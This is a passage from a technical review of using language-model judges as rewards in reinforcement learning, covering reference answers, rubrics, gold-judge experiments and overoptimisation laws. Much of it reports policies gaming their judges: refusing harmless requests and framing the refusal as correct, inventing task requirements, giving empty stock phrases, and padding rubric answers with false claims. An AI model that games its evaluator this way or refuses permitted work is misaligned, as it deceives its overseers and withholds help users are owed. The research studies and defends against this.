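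Weaker judges benefited most from RefEval. Compared with a basic prompt without a reference, it raised Llama-3-8B from 60.1% to 77.5% but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with RefEval (82.4%) than with the researchers' own prompt without a reference (83.3%). This resembles the mathematics results, in which references seemed to help the policy trained with the 1.7B judge but not the policies trained with larger judges.

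Shi and colleagues then used references for training. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40, and fine-tuned two models on the answers. Each model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, with or without the DeepSeek-V3 answer as a reference. The best and worst of the five became a preference pair for DPO.

The table shows Arena-Hard results and length-adjusted AlpacaEval results. The two middle rows and the two after them start from the fine-tuned models.

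| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| DPO, word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO, own judgements without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DPO, own judgements with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
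| DPO, scalar reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Letting the judge see the references added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The policies did about as well as those trained with ArmoRM, or better, without the preference labels that ArmoRM needs. But most of the improvement came from other training steps. Llama gained 28.9 points on AlpacaEval by imitating the references and another 13.6 by training on its own judgments made without them. Adding references to the judge's prompt brought only 5.6 more. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard also overlap for both models.

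GPT-4 models graded both benchmarks and gave DeepSeek-V3 high scores, 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. A policy can therefore raise its score by sounding more like DeepSeek-V3, whether or not its answers become more useful. The word-overlap reward only counts words and phrases shared with the reference, yet it raised Arena-Hard scores by about 10 points. The judge with references beat the word-overlap reward on every measure, by up to 19.1 points, so it was doing more than encouraging copying.

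Shi and colleagues found that references gave both models a large gain on coding and mathematics but helped Qwen much less on creative tasks. A reference is probably most useful when it contains facts or a solution that the judge can check an answer against.

They also tried references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Showing these references to the judge improved Llama's score by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Such different results from one pair of training runs suggest that the exact size of these gains is unreliable. The experiments used a single round of DPO on responses collected beforehand. Online reinforcement learning would give the policy many more chances to exploit the judge, because it keeps generating new responses and receiving rewards for them.

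### Rubrics compared with a single overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that follow a rubric for each prompt with judges that give one overall score on a fixed scale. The researchers trained policies on medical and scientific questions and tried several ways of combining the criteria into a reward. The best version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

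HealthBench uses a model to check responses against rubrics, much as the training judge did, while GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. The gain may be larger on HealthBench partly because the policy learned to write for rubrics, for example by covering more points. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test and can't measure whether medical advice is complete or clear, so it could miss real improvements.

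## Experiments that check trained policies with a stronger judge

In the experiments on open-ended tasks, language models graded the trained policies. Human graders would be more trustworthy, but they would have to grade each policy repeatedly as it changed during training. Some researchers therefore use a strong model, the gold judge, in place of people and treat its judgements as the truth. They train smaller judges on its labels, use those judges to train policies, and then grade the policies with the gold judge. If a policy's score from its training judge rises while its gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the smaller judge.

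### The original design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design to study scalar reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each reward model, either by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning. During optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell.

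They measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early rise in the gold score, and β describes its later fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could gain more from them before its gold score fell.

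Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but a policy can push length past the point where it helps. Simple random errors can't explain the fall. If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, choosing high-scoring responses still raises true quality, even though it partly selects for errors that inflate the score. A penalty on KL divergence made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance.

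More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the gain in gold score grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. Moving the policy further than log M allows adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

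### Policies that scored high by refusing

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to generative judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

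The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through GRPO, with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ the judge's own. A judge that is off by three points still earns 0.89, and one that gives no valid score gets −1. The second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

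Each judge's expected score then served as the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Running a reasoning judge took as many machines as training the policy.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed gold scores to peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either at any of four strengths, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings.

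With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Gao and colleagues' formula doesn't predict this late jump, because under it the gains in gold score shrink as the policy moves further from the starting model.

The jump came from the policies learning to refuse harmless requests and present the refusal as the correct response. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama policy and found this strategy in all of them. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. The researchers changed the instructions several times, partly to target this strategy, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

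The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a judge that compares pairs of rollouts. This policy learned to add invented requirements to the task that its own answer met. The table shows win rates after the benchmark's adjustment for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
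|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

In these results, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write scores higher than Gemini 2.5 on creative writing. The Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

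### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues then varied how they trained the judges. They measured agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, on which perfect agreement is 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also penalizes small differences in score less than large ones.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' results with the gold judge |
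|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses barely predicted whether a policy trained with that judge would earn high gold scores. The judge that used rubrics, which the gold judge had written for each instruction, agreed most often, but its policy did not score well. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but only the one trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced a policy with high gold scores.

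Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the judges' reasoning by having the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and training an 8-billion-parameter judge on each. The trained judges' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The shortest reasoning led to worse reward hacking than the middle length, and only the longest gave consistently high gold scores.

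Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate long reasoning, reached a higher peak than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but their gold scores also fell in the end. Using an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, which reasoned without any of this training, brought only small gains.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective by the gold judge's standard, and that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. But the policies that scored high refused harmless requests. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably picks up its errors too, so a trick that fools the imitator is more likely to fool the gold judge. If so, the gold scores revealed the failures of the non-reasoning judges but not the failure of the best reasoning judges, which would be more dangerous for a developer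 who watches only the gold score.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, reports almost the opposite ranking for creative writing. The gold judge was a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It gave a verdict without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

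The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 further pairs that the gold judge had relabelled. They fine-tuned the non-reasoning judges on the gold judge's verdicts. They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, using a reward for matching those verdicts, and gave them none of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate. A bonus for choosing the same story in both presentation orders had no effect under GRPO, because it only scaled the rewards in each group.

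At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judge did. The training method made a large difference. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 60.0% accurate before training, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, and 83.2% after GRPO.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies by online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

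The non-reasoning judge trained the better policy in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judges | Lead of the non-reasoning judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
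| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 67%. Five of the eight intervals lie above zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons between stories. Each policy was trained only once, so they don't include variation between training runs. Four of the settings use the same pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, so one unusually good or bad judge would affect half the results.

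A policy's peak rating also depends partly on luck. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten training steps. Averaging each policy's five best ratings reduces the effect of luck, and the non-reasoning judges still led in seven of eight settings, by 107 points on average.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from peak to end, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the last 140 steps, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies peaked sooner with this judge: the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training.

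The researchers also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. This compares single runs, so it shows only that the most accurate version isn't always the best one to train with.

Increasing the judge's size generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 when trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge produced slightly better results than the 14-billion-parameter one.

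Weakening DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped with a non-reasoning judge. The weakest penalty gave a peak gold rating of 1,122, and the strongest about 378. If the penalty acts like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the strong penalties stopped the policies well before their gold ratings could fall.

### A check with another judge

Like the judges that did well, the gold judge in this study is a Qwen3 model fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning. The researchers suggest that, on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences they had before fine-tuning. If the gold judge and the non-reasoning judges share those preferences, some of the non-reasoning judges' advantage would come from their similarity to the gold judge. The researchers haven't tested this, but they propose comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B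 on the same stories from early and late in training.

In a small check, a second judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from the two kinds of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They won 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when the training judges had 14 billion.

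This casts doubt on the size of the gold judge's preference, though it can't show which kind of judge trains better writers. The Elo leads in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply win rates of about 68% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80. Both results fall well short of that, and both intervals exclude the implied rate. Part of the shortfall is expected because the gold judge also picked which stage of each policy to compare, which favours stages it happened to overrate. The second judge is another non-reasoning Qwen3 model, so a judge from a different family might disagree even more.

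Repetition across stories is another reason for caution. With 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the non-reasoning judge began with the same line. The gold judge could not penalise this because it only compared stories written for the same prompt.

### Why accuracy and value in training come apart

Both studies found that a judge's static accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains a policy, as Huang and colleagues also found with their fine-tuned verifier. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to pairwise evaluation and poorly optimised criteria. Pairwise evaluation can't fully explain the gap, because most of Liu and colleagues' judges graded one response at a time. The collapsed probabilities that RRC's developers point to can't fully explain it either, because the judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* passed on only their verdicts.

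A simpler explanation is that accuracy counts errors without regard to what they teach. For a pair of responses, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better one relative to the worse one. DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge labels the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) if it swaps them, where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The gradients of the two losses differ by

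β · ∇Δ

so the harm from a wrong label depends on the pair. A hundred errors that push the policy in unrelated directions largely cancel out, while a hundred that all favour the same opening line add up. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore train very different policies.

It also matters which responses a judge is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares reward models' accuracy on a policy's own responses with their accuracy on responses from other sources. Reward models that did well only on responses from other sources trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on responses from a pool of other models, and the story judges were tested on human-written stories, so neither figure measures how well the judges graded the responses they saw during training.

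Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which training raises the score behind a response's probability at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time (reward 1), a mediocre one 20% of the time (reward 0.8) and bad ones otherwise (reward −1). The average reward is −0.62, so the rates are 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy will settle on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to leave it. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent one gains.

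Some errors do almost no harm, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy hardly ever writes. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold judge. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors usually predicted the gain better, but still not well. This measure also depends on the policy, so the same judge can be a good choice for one model and a bad one for another.

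### Whether the two studies conflict

At first sight, one study favours reasoning judges and the other favours non-reasoning ones. But they differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Liu and colleagues | *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reasoning |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
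| Policy training | GRPO, mostly on single scores | Online DPO on pairs |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Better by the gold judge's standard | Reasoning judges | Non-reasoning judges in 7 of 8 settings |

How the reasoning judges were trained may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained by GRPO alone, as the other study's reasoning judges were. But the other study's judges didn't always fail. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had its highest gold rating at step 460, about when the run ended, so the study doesn't show whether that rating would have fallen later. Whether judges score single answers or compare pairs seems to matter less, because Liu and colleagues' pairwise judges gave the same ranking as their pointwise ones.

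The results for non-reasoning judges are harder to reconcile. Training with these judges always led to severe reward hacking in the first study, but in the second the trained policies kept most of their gains. This may be because the second study's main runs stopped after about 460 steps, before the policies had found the judges' worst flaws. However, the steps in the two studies differ in size, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

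Another possibility is that each gold judge gave higher scores to policies whose training judge resembled it. The reasoning judges that did well in the first study had copied a reasoning gold judge, and the non-reasoning judges that did well in the second had copied a non-reasoning one. This would explain both rankings, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would be to have both gold judges, and people, grade the same trained policies.

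### What a gold judge cannot establish

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger "gold" judge from another model family to detect hacking of rubric rewards. They explain why a falling gold score is fairly good evidence that something has gone wrong. If the gold judge always scores answers one point too low, its whole curve shifts down by a point, but this can't make the curve fall while the training judge's scores rise. The argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, for instance if the policy adopts a good style that the gold judge scores too low. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at which criteria the training judge scored too generously and at how the answers themselves had changed.

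A rising gold score is much weaker evidence, because the policy may have improved or may have found a flaw that both judges share. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy manipulated a gold judge 15 times its size.

The design also leaves out any difference between the gold judge's preferences and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. The 79% agreement with Reddit votes measures part of this difference, but only for human-written stories. Nobody has measured how often the gold judge agrees with readers about stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps.

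Adding a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Although GPT-4.1 uses different instructions on Arena-Hard and compares answers instead of scoring them, the same trick fooled both it and gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues found the false refusals by reading the answers.

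## Policies that learned to exploit their judge

The false refusals were persuasive enough to fool two strong judges, but some policies have earned high rewards with responses that no human reader would accept. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with the same short phrase, which announces a solution but doesn't contain one. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

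Whether a run collapses like this depends partly on chance. Su and colleagues used the same judge in some of their experiments, and their policies improved. Gupta and Joshi describe training a policy on MATH against a yes-or-no judge with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with.

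### How often judges accept empty responses

Zhao and colleagues next tested many judges on ten responses with no content, such as punctuation and stock openings. They showed the judges the reference answer each time and instructed the general models to reject anything unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses, averaged over all ten. The first column uses the multi-subject exam questions that Su and colleagues collected.

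| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Retrained judge, 7B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrained judge, 32B | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The 72-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. This would explain why the 72B model did worst on GSM8K, which had the easiest questions.

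### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · f

A trick is rewarded Npf times per training step on average, where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts half the time is rewarded about 5.1 times per step. A trick that appears in only 0.3% of rollouts is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

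Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems to study how it learned to exploit its judge. On its own, the policy almost never used any of the 14 tricks they studied, so they added the tricks to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The policy then exploited its judge in 12 of the main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six.

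These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policies exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained policies with both models. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the tricks on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

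No policy trained on easy problems exploited its judge. GRPO gives a rewarded response, whether correct or a trick, a larger advantage when few other responses in its group are rewarded. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems, so a successful trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of responses to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

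Exposure is easy to measure before training, but only for tricks the developer already knows about. It also predicts only the first trick a policy learns. In several runs, the policy later switched to another trick that the judge accepted more often. A larger policy might also find tricks that no one has thought of.

### Blocking tricks and retraining the judge

Blocking a known trick with a rule is the most obvious defence, and it failed in all four runs that Lyu and colleagues repeated with one trick blocked: the policy still exploited the judge. In two of those runs, they blocked the trick that the policy had originally exploited first, and it exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Zhao and colleagues found new empty responses by searching for text similar to the known ones, and GPT-4o accepted these 5% to 26% of the time, depending on the dataset.

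Zhao and colleagues instead retrained the judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences incorrect, added them to Su and colleagues' 160,000 verdicts, and fine-tuned two judges on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

The extra examples did little harm to ordinary judging. On 500 normal responses, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' judge. Su and colleagues' judge already rejected nearly all the empty responses on four of the five datasets, so the new examples helped most clearly on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average false positive rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges only on fixed responses, so we don't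 know whether a policy trained against them would find other flaws.

Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. With Qwen2.5-72B, it lowered the false positive rate on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. The 72B model's false positive rate on GSM8K dropped to zero, which supports the idea that the model had been solving the problems itself. But on NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Outside mathematics, a judge also often needs the question to compare answers.

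Lyu and colleagues' results for xVerify are stronger evidence, because they come from training. xVerify accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy didn't exploit it in any of six runs. Like Su and colleagues' judge, it is fine-tuned to compare answers with references and gives its verdict without reasoning. That combination seems to resist empty responses well, but it may not protect against exploitation on open-ended tasks, where every policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking.

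### Convincing wrong answers and panels of judges

A judge can reject every empty response and still accept ordinary mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example in which a policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. A Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the solution. Late in training, this judge accepted about half of the policy's wrong answers, and the other judges in the study accepted 76% to 99%. Filters for empty text can't catch such answers, because almost every sentence in them is correct.

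A policy can learn to fool several judges at once. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a reward that required three judges, none of which saw a reference answer, to accept a response. Training with this reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same. Another judge, which was not used in the reward, also accepted more wrong answers, with the share rising from 56% to 85%. The policy apparently learned to write wrong answers that convince language models in general.

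The same paper's more successful defence, described earlier, makes the judge commit to its own answer first, but it was audited on only 128 problems. Panels also can't remove a doubt that all their members share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a policy turns such a doubt into refusals even when a jury of judges provides the reward.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

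A policy trained with rubrics can exploit either the judge that applies them or the rubrics themselves, though rubrics should leave less room for exploitation because they divide a vague judgement into specific ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that graded the policy's responses but had no part in its training.

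The exploitation rate measures the training judge's errors against a three-member panel that uses the same rubrics. It is calculated every 25 steps as the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%. This probably understates the problem, because a criterion isn't counted as an error if even one panel member accepts it.

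They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b:

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies did no better. In medicine, the rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% with the weak judge and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

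The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. In the earlier rubric for a child's fever, one criterion asks for the dose of paracetamol by weight. A judge might accept a dose that isn't based on weight, because it meets part of the criterion. It might also infer a dose that the response never states, or accept a general remark about medicines because the topic is right. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

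To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

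The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting, with about 90% on things a response should contain and only 8.6% on errors or faults it should avoid. A policy can earn most of the points by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. Nobody has yet shown that different weights would prevent this. The finding also relies on language models' overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's grades on single criteria with people's grades, but they didn't check the overall preferences this way.

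### When to stop, and how to change the rubric

A developer can limit the damage by stopping training before the policy gets worse, but the weak judge's scores kept rising to the end and gave no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each prompt, and compare how likely the policy finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

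gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

where the log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them.

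This can show when a policy has stopped improving on the rubric, but it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained policy when it judged without the rubric.

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy never trains on the same version of the rubric twice. They test it with their gold judge on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The method targets tricks that work on particular criteria, but it can't supply a missing criterion, such as one that penalises false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins, which could address that problem if the developer can find the faults in advance.

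In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a rubric judge and have an AI agent search the training logs for the point where hacking starts. Because they know which bias they planted, they can check the agent's answer. A natural bias may be harder to detect, since several can act at once.

### Rewards for open-ended science questions

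Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared three rewards on the same 100,000 open-ended science questions. The first was a yes-or-no verdict from a judge that saw the reference answer. The second was the weighted average of rubric criteria from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The third, their own SciRubric, adds a separate check of the final answer:

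R = (w_ans · j_ans + Σ w_i · j_i) / (w_ans + Σ w_i)

Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and j_i is 1 if the response satisfies criterion i. The final answer has a weight of 4, while each criterion has a weight between 0.3 and 1. They tested the policies on GPQA-Diamond and on GPQA-General, a version of the same questions without multiple-choice options:

| Reward | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
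|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted rubric criteria | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| SciRubric | 50.8 | 23.6 |

Training with the yes-or-no verdict made the policy worse on both tests. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a test grader's preferences can't explain the drop there. In an early run, the judge had accepted placeholders as answers, and the policy soon wrote only placeholders. Chen and colleagues then told the judge to check that an answer was complete and meaningful. That dealt with the placeholders, but the judge still made serious errors, such as accepting an answer that, by the researchers' count, gave only one of the four medical conditions in the reference.

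With the weighted rubric, responses grew to more than 8,192 tokens within 100 steps as the policy optimized for satisfying as many criteria as possible. Chen and colleagues also blame the small spread of the rubric's rewards, which had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for SciRubric. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. But when true scores are close together, the judge's errors account for more of the difference between rewards.

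SciRubric makes it harder, but not impossible, to earn a high reward with a wrong answer. In the paper's example rubric, the weights of the criteria add up to 11, so the final answer counts for 4 of 15 points. A response that satisfied every criterion but got the final answer wrong would still earn a reward of 0.73. The paper suggests an optional limit that would generally keep rewards for wrong answers at or below 0.5.

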